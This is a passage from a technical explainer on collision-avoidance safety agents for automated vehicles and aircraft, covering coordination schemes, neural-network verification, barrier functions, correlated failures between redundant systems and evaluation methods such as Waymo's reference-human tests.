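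If A slows down at 2 m/s² and B keeps its speed, B leaves the area after 2.65 seconds and A enters it after 2.76, so the cars just miss each other. The same manoeuvre works for B if A keeps its speed. But if both agents choose it, both cars arrive after 2.76 seconds and collide. Agents that keep checking would notice this and brake harder, but then both cars might stop and wait for each other indefinitely.

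If A accelerates at 2 m/s² while B slows down at the same rate, A is clear almost 0.6 seconds before B arrives. This is safer than having only one car react, but the cars need a way to agree on which goes first.

Robots can sometimes avoid each other without communicating if they all follow the same rule. In Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), each robot in a pair calculates the smallest change in the pair's relative velocity that would prevent a collision, then makes half of that change. If two robots need to add 1 m/s of sideways velocity between them, each adds 0.5 m/s in opposite directions. This prevents them from both swerving too far, detecting a clear path, and swerving back.

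The rule works less well if one robot doesn't cooperate. The other adds 0.5 m/s, still needs another 0.5, adds half of that, and so on. After four steps it has made 94% of the change, which may be enough for slow robots but not for cars about to collide. Cars also can't move sideways as freely as many robots can. The method that intervened so often in Tsai and Hariri's driving experiment was an adaptation of ORCA.

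### How aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

Airliners use direct communication instead. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) contacts the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one is closest to the airliner. If that time falls below a limit, typically between 15 and 35 seconds depending on altitude, the pilots receive an instruction to climb or descend.

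Two aircraft with TCAS coordinate their advice. When one chooses to climb, it sends a message telling the other not to pass above it, so the other has to descend or stay below. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule makes the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverse its choice, so the two systems don't have to agree on which manoeuvre is best.

A collision on 1 July 2002 showed the danger of ignoring this advice. A Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, Germany, when an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

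The two TCAS units had given compatible advice, but it became dangerous for one crew to follow its advice because the other crew did the opposite of what it was told. Later versions are better at detecting that two aircraft are still converging vertically, and can reverse the advice. The planned successor, ACAS X, selects advice from tables that engineers optimise in advance, using a model in which pilots may respond late or not at all. ACAS X also exchanges coordination messages. Its version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can advise turns as well, and researchers have tested verification methods on neural networks that imitate its tables.

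Road traffic is harder to coordinate than air traffic. Cars can't climb or descend to avoid each other, many may meet at one junction, and they often have less than two seconds to react. Pedestrians and cyclists don't carry transponders.

### Coordinating cars from the roadside

*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moves the decision to a roadside unit. Each participating car sends the unit its position, speed, planned trajectory and a compressed view of its surroundings. The unit combines this with its own sensor data and predicts everyone's movements for the next three seconds. It looks for cars that are about to collide or run a stop signal, cars that have stopped without good reason, and cars that are waiting for each other.

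The unit intervenes only in cars whose plans it classifies as unsafe. It generates several trajectories for each of these cars, always including one that brakes, and discards those that leave the road or hit other traffic. It then searches for the combination of non-conflicting trajectories with the lowest total penalty. A trajectory's penalty is higher if it departs from the car's intended route or passes close to others, and braking has the highest penalty.

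At the crossing, the unit would reject any combination in which A and B enter together. Where possible, it would let one proceed while the other slows down, rather than stop both. It would then store which car goes first, so the cars don't keep exchanging priority. If it found no compatible combination, all the affected cars would brake.

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this system, called CoSafe, in CARLA on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars as well as other traffic. For three of their seven driving systems, they could compare it with ARGUS, an agent that protects each car separately. These are the combined totals:

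| Protection | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 14 |
| ARGUS in each car | 61 | 40 |
| CoSafe | 20 | 8 |

Separate agents prevented most collisions but almost tripled the number of deadlocks. CoSafe reduced both. Part of its advantage over ARGUS comes from the roadside unit, which can detect vehicles hidden from an individual car. Across all seven driving systems, CoSafe reduced collisions by 92% and all the violations it checks for by 88%.

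To isolate the effect of coordination, the researchers kept CoSafe's information and hazard detection but changed how it selected trajectories. They used one driving system for this test:

| Selection method | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21 | 4 |
| Best trajectory for each car separately | 82 | 1 |
| Fixed order of priority | 18 | 2 |
| Random waiting after a conflict | 26 | 8 |
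| Joint selection | 2 | 1 |

Choosing each unsafe car's trajectory separately caused almost four times as many collisions as not intervening. This probably exaggerates the danger of separate agents, because each choice accounted for the other unsafe cars' positions but not for the new trajectories that the unit was selecting for them. With the same driving system, ARGUS had only 10 collisions. But the result of choosing separately confirms that good information about the scene doesn't prevent conflicts if each car acts on it independently.

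About one in six of CoSafe's interventions was false, meaning that the unprotected cars committed no violation in the following three seconds. Its remaining failures often began when cars were already too close together. None of its trajectories included reversing, so the unit could only signal the cars to brake, which often turned a likely collision into a deadlock.

The system also worked when cars on the same route used different driving software, which is closer to conditions on public roads. Collisions fell from 51 to 9, and deadlocks from 6 to 2.

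CoSafe depends on its messages arriving in time. With no disturbance, the test system had 2 collisions and a success rate (routes completed without a violation) of 83%. With a half-second delay, it had 6 collisions and a success rate of 67%. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 7 metres in that time, so delayed instructions are based on a scene that has already changed. When 30% of messages were lost, the system had 3 collisions and a success rate of 76%.

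A car that receives no instruction follows its own plan, even though the roadside unit has judged that plan unsafe. Other cars may be following trajectories that assume it will give way, much as the Boeing's crew descended while TCAS was telling the Tupolev's crew to climb. Occasional message loss is less dangerous because a new instruction soon follows. If the unit sends four messages a second and loses 30% of them independently, the chance of losing four in a row is only 0.8%. A broken transmitter or a blocked signal could interrupt communication for much longer, and Wang, Lu and colleagues didn't test that. They disrupted only the messages sent to the cars, not the information the cars send back.

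## What can be proved about the agent?

A collision-avoidance agent may pass millions of simulated tests and still fail in a situation that falls between them. A proof can rule out failure in every situation it covers, whether or not anyone has tested it. But "proved safe" can mean very different things:

- In a given range of situations, the agent's network never produces a particular wrong command.
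- In a mathematical model of traffic, a vehicle protected by the agent never collides.
- On a real road, a vehicle protected by the agent never collides.

Engineers can prove statements about the commands a small network outputs and about collisions in simple models. Nobody can prove such statements about collisions on real roads, because they depend on facts about tyres, cameras and other drivers that engineers can only establish by measurement.

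An agent is easier to verify than a driving policy, partly because its objective, never hitting the obstacle, can be written as an inequality about distance and speed, whereas no formula captures good driving. The agent can also work from a few numbers instead of camera images, so its network can be small. This helps because the time needed to check a network can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with its number of units.

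### Checking every input to a network

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

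*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain range of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Distances and speeds vary continuously, so no number of tests could cover the whole range.

The proof works because the network's units are simple. Each one adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is active) or zero if it is negative (inactive). Once a solver fixes which units are active, the network is linear, and standard methods can search it completely.

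Suppose a network with only two units sets the braking, in m/s², from the distance *d* to an obstacle in metres:

braking = max(0, 20 − d) − max(0, 12 − d)

An engineer wants to prove that it brakes at 6 m/s² or more whenever the obstacle is within 14 metres. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a distance in that range at which the braking is weaker. The unit that computes 20 − d is always active there, because 20 − d is at least 6. The other unit could be in either state, so the solver splits the problem into two linear cases:

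- If *d* is 12 or less, the unit is active and the braking is (20 − d) − (12 − d) = 8.
- If *d* is between 12 and 14, the unit is inactive and the braking is 20 − d, which is at least 6.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds at every distance up to 14 metres.

With 300 units, each in one of two states, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them. It temporarily allows a mismatch between a unit's input and output, then repairs it, and splits the problem into that unit's two cases only after five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of each unit's possible values. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, these ranges determined the states of all the others.

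Even so, the proofs took a long time:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" keeps a good score if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| "Strong right" if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
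| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. But a counterexample can also mean that the property was too strict. Katz and colleagues had expected "clear of conflict" never to be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. They found counterexamples in 35 networks, but later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

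None of these results shows that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues left that for future work.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster since then, and they compete every year on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next year's contest, which had 30 sets. One set consists of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Some of these questions originally took days to answer, but three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

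Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 questions, and it settled 38 of 60 on a set of image problems chosen partly for their difficulty. These questions also cover only whether a network would still give one particular picture the same label if every pixel changed slightly. To verify a driving policy that works from camera images, engineers would need to prove something about every possible picture of a road with a pedestrian on it, and nobody can define that set mathematically.

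Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error while settling more than 3,000 questions. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

One set of problems comes closer to what a collision-avoidance agent needs. Its networks combine a controller, a model of the system it controls and a boundary around the safe situations. Each situation is described by two to six variables. Three tools settled all 12 questions in this set, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

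### A boundary that the vehicle cannot cross

A barrier function defines such a boundary by assigning a number B to every situation. B is negative in all unsafe situations and zero on the boundary. If B always rises at the boundary while the agent is acting, the vehicle can't cross it.

For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable barrier function is

B = d − v²/14

where *d* is the distance in metres and *v* the speed in m/s. The second term is the distance needed to stop at 7 m/s². The agent takes over when B reaches zero and brakes at 8 m/s². Each second, the distance then shrinks by *v*, while the stopping distance shrinks by 2v × 8/14, or 8v/7. B therefore changes at a rate of

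−v + 8v/7 = v/7

This is positive while the vehicle is moving, so B never becomes negative and the vehicle stops before the obstacle. At 50 km/h, the agent takes over at 13.8 metres and the vehicle stops with 1.7 metres to spare.

This proof doesn't depend on the driving policy, which can propose anything while B is positive, provided that the agent takes over in time. The main advantage of verifying the agent is that a proof about a small component then applies to a vehicle whose driving policy is far too large to verify.

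Few real controllers allow such a short calculation. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, trained a neural network to keep a simulated car on its path, then trained a second network as the barrier function, B. They divided the area around the boundary into small cells and calculated the lowest rate at which B could change in each one. They certified a cell if this rate was positive. Otherwise, they added situations that violated the condition to the training data and trained the barrier function again.

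They call the result an almost-barrier, because part of the boundary remains uncertified:

| Simulated car | Target speed | Rounds of retraining | Boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model without tyre slip | 30 m/s | 50 | 99.05% |
| Model with tyre slip | 10 m/s | 440 | 86.4% |
| Racing simulator | 20 m/s | 587 | 91.14% |

The uncertified share does not measure how likely the car is to leave the path, because the car might rarely come near the gaps or might meet them in every sharp bend. Some gaps may also be harmless, since the calculated lower limit can be too low. The locations of the gaps are known, so Qin and colleagues built a monitor that marks the situations from which the car could reach a gap within 50 time steps. They intended it to alert a human operator, but it could also trigger a collision-avoidance agent.

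The guarantees for the certified parts are less certain than the braking proof. Qin and colleagues estimated the car's motion from samples and assumed that it changes smoothly between them. For the two harder cars, they used a barrier function that depended only on the car's distance from the centre of the path and its angle to the path. They filled in speed and other missing values from the most similar recorded situation. None of the tests included obstacles or other vehicles.

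### What a proof assumes about the road

The braking proof is correct, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions. It requires the agent to know the distance and speed, the obstacle to stay still, the tyres to grip well enough, and the brakes to reach full force immediately. The next table shows what happens at 50 km/h if one assumption fails and the agent still takes over when it calculates that B is zero:

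| Assumption | How it might fail | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct perception | The measured distance is 20% too long | 11 km/h |
| Bounded behaviour of others | The obstacle is a car rolling towards the vehicle at 2 m/s | 20 km/h (combined) |
| Tyre grip | The road allows only 6 m/s² | 19 km/h |
| No delay | Braking starts 0.2 seconds late | 15 km/h |
| Vehicle dynamics | The braking force takes 0.3 seconds to build up | 8 km/h |

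Engineers can include most of these effects in the barrier function, for example by adding the distance covered during the delay. Each addition replaces an assumption with a weaker one, such as that the delay never exceeds 0.2 seconds. Such a limit still has to match the actual vehicle. Three collisions occurred under ShieldNN's agent despite its safety proof, probably because the simulated car moved differently from the model in the proof.

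Accurate perception is the hardest assumption to replace, because perception errors depend on weather, light and whatever is in view. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee covers obstacles that the driving policy misses, but only if everything else works. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) take a more general approach. Their method estimates how wrong perception might be and acts on the most dangerous possibility, rather than trying to make perception accurate.

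Their simulated car follows another one and keeps to its lane, using neural networks that detect vehicles and lane markings in camera images. The researchers recorded 5,000 pairs of true and perceived situations in varied weather. They used these pairs to train another network, which takes a perceived situation and estimates the range of true situations that could have produced it. For instance, if the camera system estimates that a car is 30 metres ahead, the range might run from 24 to 33 metres. The controller would then act as if the car were 24 metres away.

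Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the vehicle safe under three conditions. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, the true situation must always lie within the predicted range, and any action that is safe in a riskier situation must also be safe in a less risky one. The last condition is reasonable for braking, since a braking force that is enough for a car 24 metres ahead is also enough for one 30 metres ahead. It doesn't always hold for steering, because if the vehicle might be close to either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other.

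The tests covered 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The vehicle was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but when it used the camera system it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe.

In the 12 remaining failures, the true situation fell outside the predicted range at some point, so the proof no longer applied. On separate test data, the range contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, the chance of 100 consecutive time steps without one would be about one in 10,000, so many misses must have been harmless or bunched together.

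The steering controller also made a large difference. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and six with the third, although the camera system was the same. Some controllers evidently tolerate a wrong estimate better than others, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

The method assumes that perception errors stay within a learned range, instead of assuming that perception is correct. Engineers can measure how often the errors stay within that range, but only for conditions like those in their data. Guan and Li's theorem has a similar weakness, because it requires exact knowledge of sets that their agent has to learn.

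### What retraining does to a proof

A proof about a neural network applies only to one set of parameters. If the ACAS Xu developers retrain a network to remove the counterexample, they have to check all its other properties again, because any of them might now fail. A learned barrier function is similarly specific to the controller it was trained for. When Qin and colleagues replaced their neural controller with two conventional ones, the car crossed the barrier.

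Developers can preserve the proof by freezing the agent. They can then keep training the driving policy, since the proof doesn't depend on it, but they still have to check that the new policy stays within the situations the proof covers. For example, a proof that assumes speeds of up to 60 km/h no longer applies if the policy has learned to drive at 80 km/h.

Developers can instead verify the agent again after each update. This is now practical for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, since all 186 questions would take at most six hours at the competition's time limit. That is fast enough for every software release, but not for each of the many thousands of small updates within a training run. If the new network fails the check, the developers also have to retrain it and verify it again. Training for 587 rounds in the racing simulator, for example, took Qin and colleagues more than seven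 hours.

A third option is to leave the agent unverified and place a small proved check after it, as in the Simplex architecture. The agent can brake, steer or accelerate freely as long as the check confirms that B will remain positive. Otherwise, the check applies the brakes. Developers can then retrain both the driving policy and the agent without redoing the proof.

However, the check limits the agent to situations that the simple fallback can handle. At 100 km/h, B reaches zero 55 metres from an obstacle, but the vehicle needs only 36 metres to swerve around it and straighten out. The check would therefore override the agent at 55 metres, even if the agent had planned a safe swerve at 40. If a pedestrian stepped out 45 metres ahead, the check would make the vehicle brake. Braking at 8 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at 43 km/h, when a swerve might have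 avoided the collision. Designers therefore need a rule for situations that are already outside the boundary, and the sensible choice is probably to let the learned agent act without a guarantee.

For a vehicle on public roads, the proved check seems the best of these options where braking is enough, because its proof still holds after every update. If the proof must also cover swerves, freezing or re-verifying the agent makes more sense, provided the network is small enough to verify.

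### Is a provable agent too cautious?

A proof has to hold in the worst case it covers, so an agent designed to satisfy it may intervene when nothing is wrong. If the braking proof has to cover an icy road where the car can decelerate at only 2 m/s², the agent must act 48 metres from an obstacle at 50 km/h, instead of 13.8 metres. On a dry road, nearly all of those early interventions would be unnecessary.

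The evidence on how much this caution matters is mixed. In Miao and colleagues' tests, acting on the most dangerous possibility made the drives that it rescued take an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, and never more than 5.2% longer. This is encouraging, but a car that follows another loses little time by leaving a larger gap, so travel time barely reflects the extra caution. Busy city traffic, where other drivers cut into large gaps, would be a harder test. Bansal and colleagues' agent, by contrast, made many unnecessary stops, but far fewer once it had lane information, so most of its excessive caution came from missing information rather than from the proof.

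Engineers can also prove that an agent is not too cautious in particular situations. One of the ACAS Xu properties limits how badly "clear of conflict" can score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, which was meant to help rule out unnecessary turns. A similar property for a car's agent could be that it never brakes for an obstacle more than 100 metres away at 50 km/h. An agent that brakes all the time would violate this property, even though it would satisfy any property about avoiding collisions.

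## How much safer is the pair than the driving policy alone?

A collision-avoidance agent prevents some crashes and causes others, because it sometimes brakes or swerves when nothing is wrong. The crash rate of the pair is therefore

crash rate = driving-policy failures × share the agent misses + false interventions × chance that each causes a crash

A driving-policy failure is a situation in which the policy would crash if left alone. The agent's miss rate is the share of these failures that it doesn't prevent, including those where it reacts in time but chooses a manoeuvre that doesn't work.

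Suppose the driving policy fails once per 100,000 km. The agent intervenes falsely once per 10,000 km, and each false intervention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash. The table also shows what happens if the policy becomes 100 times better and the agent stays the same:

| Crashes per ten million km | No agent | Agent misses 10% | Agent misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fails once per 100,000 km | 100 | 11 | 61 |
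| Policy fails once per ten million km | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

With the original policy, even the weaker agent prevents more than a third of the crashes. With the better policy, both agents make the vehicle less safe, because false interventions alone cause one crash per ten million km, which equals the policy's crash rate without an agent. Guan and Li's agent had a similar break-even point, at a policy that fails in about 1.8% of scenarios.

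An agent therefore has to improve along with the policy. To halve the better policy's crash rate, the agent that misses 10% would have to cut its false interventions to one per 25,000 km. The agent that misses 60% couldn't halve that rate even with no false interventions.

The chance that a false intervention causes a crash also depends on when it happens. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. Its monitoring software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. A car's agent might likewise mistake a sharp but necessary swerve by the driving policy for an error and brake suddenly when braking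 would do the most harm.

### Why the two fail together

If engineers measure an agent's miss rate on a broad set of dangerous scenes, they may underestimate how often it will miss the driving policy's failures, which aren't a random sample of those scenes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 dangerous scenes are hard, perhaps because of low sun. The agent fails in 64 of these and in 36 of the other 900, which is 10% overall. The driving policy fails in 14 of the hard scenes and one of the others. Even if their failures are unrelated within each group, the agent will miss an average of nine of the policy's 15 failures, or 60%.

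In general, the probability that both fail in a randomly chosen scene is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are their overall failure probabilities. The second term is the covariance, which measures how far their chances of failure, θ_A and θ_B, rise and fall together from scene to scene. In the example, p_A × p_B is 0.0015 and the covariance is 0.0075, so five-sixths of the joint failures come from the shared difficulty.

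Some scenes are hard for both the policy and the agent, but developers can add to the failures they share. If both use the same camera, glare affects both. If both were trained on the same recordings, those recordings may not include an overturned lorry. A simulator that overstates tyre grip teaches both to brake too late, and engineers who misunderstand a traffic rule may build the mistake into both.

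Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separate development is enough to prevent this. They had 27 students at two universities independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all the programs on the same million random inputs.

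Individually, the programs were very reliable; six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In the experiment, this happened 1,255 times.

In one pair, program 20 failed on 936 inputs, and program 3, from the other university, failed on 325 of those (35%), though it failed on only 0.23% of all inputs. An engineer who used program 3 as a backup for program 20 and assumed the two failed independently would have underestimated the backup's miss rate by a factor of about 150. But of the 90 pairs with one program from each university in which both programs failed at least once, 54 had no failures in common.

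Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the program rounded its numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which another team had already used and Knight and Leveson had corrected. They stress that the result comes from one small program and doesn't show that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

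In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Models from several companies produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

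Redundancy still helped. When three programs voted on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, but they would have fallen below one if the programs had failed independently. Similarly, a second decision-maker in a car could be well worth having and still prevent far fewer crashes than its developers calculated.

### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the independence problem if one of the two systems is very simple. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The other system might be free of faults because it is hard-wired and needs no software.

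For such a backup, they replace the question of how often it fails with the question of how likely it is to contain any fault at all. If it contains none, the pair can't fail. If it contains one, they assume the worst, which is that the backup fails every time the main system does. The probability that the pair fails when needed is then at most

p_A × p_B

where p_A is the main system's probability of failure and p_B is now the probability that the backup contains a fault. Multiplying is valid here because a hard situation makes the main system more likely to fail but has no effect on whether the backup's design contains a fault.

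The failure estimate also includes a term for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a mistaken safety requirement. If the main system fails one time in 1,000, the backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and common causes defeat both systems one time in 100,000, the total is about two in 100,000. Half of this comes from the common causes, so making the backup even simpler could at most halve the total.

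For a system that monitors another one continuously, as a collision-avoidance agent does, they derive a formula much like the one for the pair's crash rate:

risk = c₁(M₁ + F_A P₁) + c₂(M₂ + F_B P₂)

The first half covers missed failures, each with a cost of c₁. F_A is the main system's failure rate, P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss failures, and M₁ is the rate of missed failures caused by shared parts, such as sensors. The second half covers false alarms, each with a cost of c₂. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, F_B is how often a monitor with such a fault would raise them, and M₂ is the rate of false alarms caused by shared parts.

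Suppose a driving policy fails ten times per million km, and one of those failures comes from a sensor it shares with the agent. If the agent has a 1% chance of containing a fault, it misses an average of at most 1 + 9 × 0.01, or 1.09, failures per million km. This figure is an average because the engineers don't know whether the agent has a fault. A faultless agent would miss one failure per million km, while a faulty one could miss all ten.

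This argument might apply to a distance rule with a proved check, but only to its logic. It doesn't apply to a neural network that reads camera images, because nobody expects the network to be faultless. The distance rule still acts on a measured distance, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that a measurement represents the real danger better in some cases than in others, so they treat its accuracy as a matter of reliability, not perfection.

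They also describe a case where the backup worked but the rest of the system ignored its alarm. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks had plenty. Both fuel-control computers had faults, and the one in charge could not send commands to the pumps. Another computer monitored the fuel levels independently, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed completely. The designers had probably added this condition to prevent false alarms.

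### A better driving policy, a worse pair

The miss rate can also change while the agent stays the same. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested one agent with five versions of a driving policy, saved at successive stages of its reinforcement learning. The agent used lidar, while the policy used other sensors. The agent had no learned parts and braked when an obstacle ahead was too close for the vehicle's speed.

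The researchers first recorded each drive in CARLA without the agent, until the vehicle crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the drive and let the agent brake during the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They ran 600 drives for each version at each of four traffic levels. These are the results with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| Version of the driving policy | Crashes per km without agent | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with agent |
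|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each was paired with the agent. In normal traffic, the agent prevented 76% of version 2's crashes and 57% of version 5's. The policy had apparently learned to handle many of the situations in which the agent could have prevented a crash, so the agent couldn't prevent a larger share of the failures that remained. Using different sensors did not prevent this.

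The fall in the share of crashes prevented is probably too large to be due to chance. The 18% increase is less certain, because each figure is based on at most 600 crashes. But the pair with version 5 also did worse than the pair with version 2 at the other three traffic levels, by 4% to 14%. Both pairs were still much safer than the pair with version 1, so training didn't make the pair worse overall.

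All five versions came from a single training run, and even the best one crashed every 3.4 km in normal traffic. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common or large it is in real cars.

The test also left out the second half of the crash-rate formula, because the agent could brake only when a crash was coming. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten steps a second. It would have needed far fewer false alarms to be usable on a real road.

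Developers therefore can't measure the miss rate once and reuse it for every new driving policy. Averaged over the four traffic levels, a prediction based on the miss rate from version 2 would have been 0.107 crashes per km for the pair with version 5, but the actual figure was 0.174. An agent that developers refit after each update might keep up better, but this study didn't include one.

### Weighing safety against lost progress

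A miss rate says nothing about false interventions, so developers need other measures as well. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three. They designed them for systems that check a neural network's perception, but the definitions also suit a collision-avoidance agent:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the agent minus the score without it.
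- Residual hazard is the score that a flawless system would achieve minus the score with the agent.
- Availability cost is the progress score without the agent minus the score with it.

Each score is an average over all the situations the vehicle might meet, weighted by how common they are. The scores include what happens later, so a needless stop that leads to a rear-end collision reduces the safety gain.

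In the invented example with a 10% miss rate, the original policy has 100 crashes per ten million km and the pair has 11. If each crash counts as one point, the safety gain is 89 and the residual hazard is 11. With the better policy, the safety gain is −0.1, so the pair crashes slightly more often than the policy alone, even though the agent still prevents 90% of the policy's crashes.

Whether an agent is worth having can depend on how much weight each result is given. Bansal and colleagues' agent without lane information, for example, greatly improved safety when the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane but greatly reduced availability when it was in the next lane. To combine the two results, a developer would have to know how often vehicles meet each kind of obstacle and how many lost trips are worth one prevented crash.

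Guerin and colleagues warn that all three measures apply only to the model and conditions tested, and the driving study by Terrosi and colleagues illustrates why.

### Waymo's reference human

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its vehicles with a model of a human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which the company used when preparing its driverless services in San Francisco and Phoenix. The method tests the whole driving system, not a separate collision-avoidance agent, in conflicts that another road user starts, such as by running a red light.

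The model represents a sober driver who is already watching when the conflict begins. Real drivers can't always match this, because everyone looks away occasionally. The model's response time comes from data on attentive human drivers, who respond faster when a danger develops more suddenly. In each scenario, Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, although a real driver must choose without knowing the outcome.

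The model is a demanding standard. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes and substituted the model for the driver who had to respond, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo gives the model an even faster response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

To choose scenarios, engineers list the possible combinations of road users, road layouts and manoeuvres. They check the list against crash databases, recordings of human near-crashes and Waymo's own test drives. They concentrate on scenarios where a collision is avoidable but not easy to avoid. To see whether a group of scenarios is informative, they run the human model with several response times. If slower responses don't lead to significantly more collisions, they add scenarios to the group.

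Most of the scenarios come from sensor recordings made on a test track, where drivers can act out a conflict at a safe distance. Engineers then change the other vehicles' positions or speeds in simulation to make the conflict more urgent. They create the most dangerous scenarios entirely in simulation.

To pass, the driving system must do at least as well as the model in every group of similar conflicts, so a good result with cars can't offset a bad one with cyclists. Waymo compares both the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted probability of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

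A pass shows that the system handles these conflicts as well as an attentive human would, but not how often it will crash. Kusano and colleagues don't weight the scenarios by how common they are, and they say the method isn't meant to produce a crash rate. The method also excludes sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately.

The method provides little information about false interventions, which is the more serious gap when measuring a collision-avoidance agent. Every scenario contains a real conflict, and the test doesn't estimate the risk that someone else will hit the vehicle after it brakes or changes lanes. The collision count also leaves out impacts to the vehicle's rear and impacts while it is stationary.

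Developers could adapt the method by running every scenario twice, with the agent on and off. The human model would help them separate failures that a good agent should have prevented from those that were probably unavoidable. They would also have to add scenarios in which the driving policy itself creates the danger, and many hours of uneventful driving to count false interventions.

### Why road mileage isn't enough

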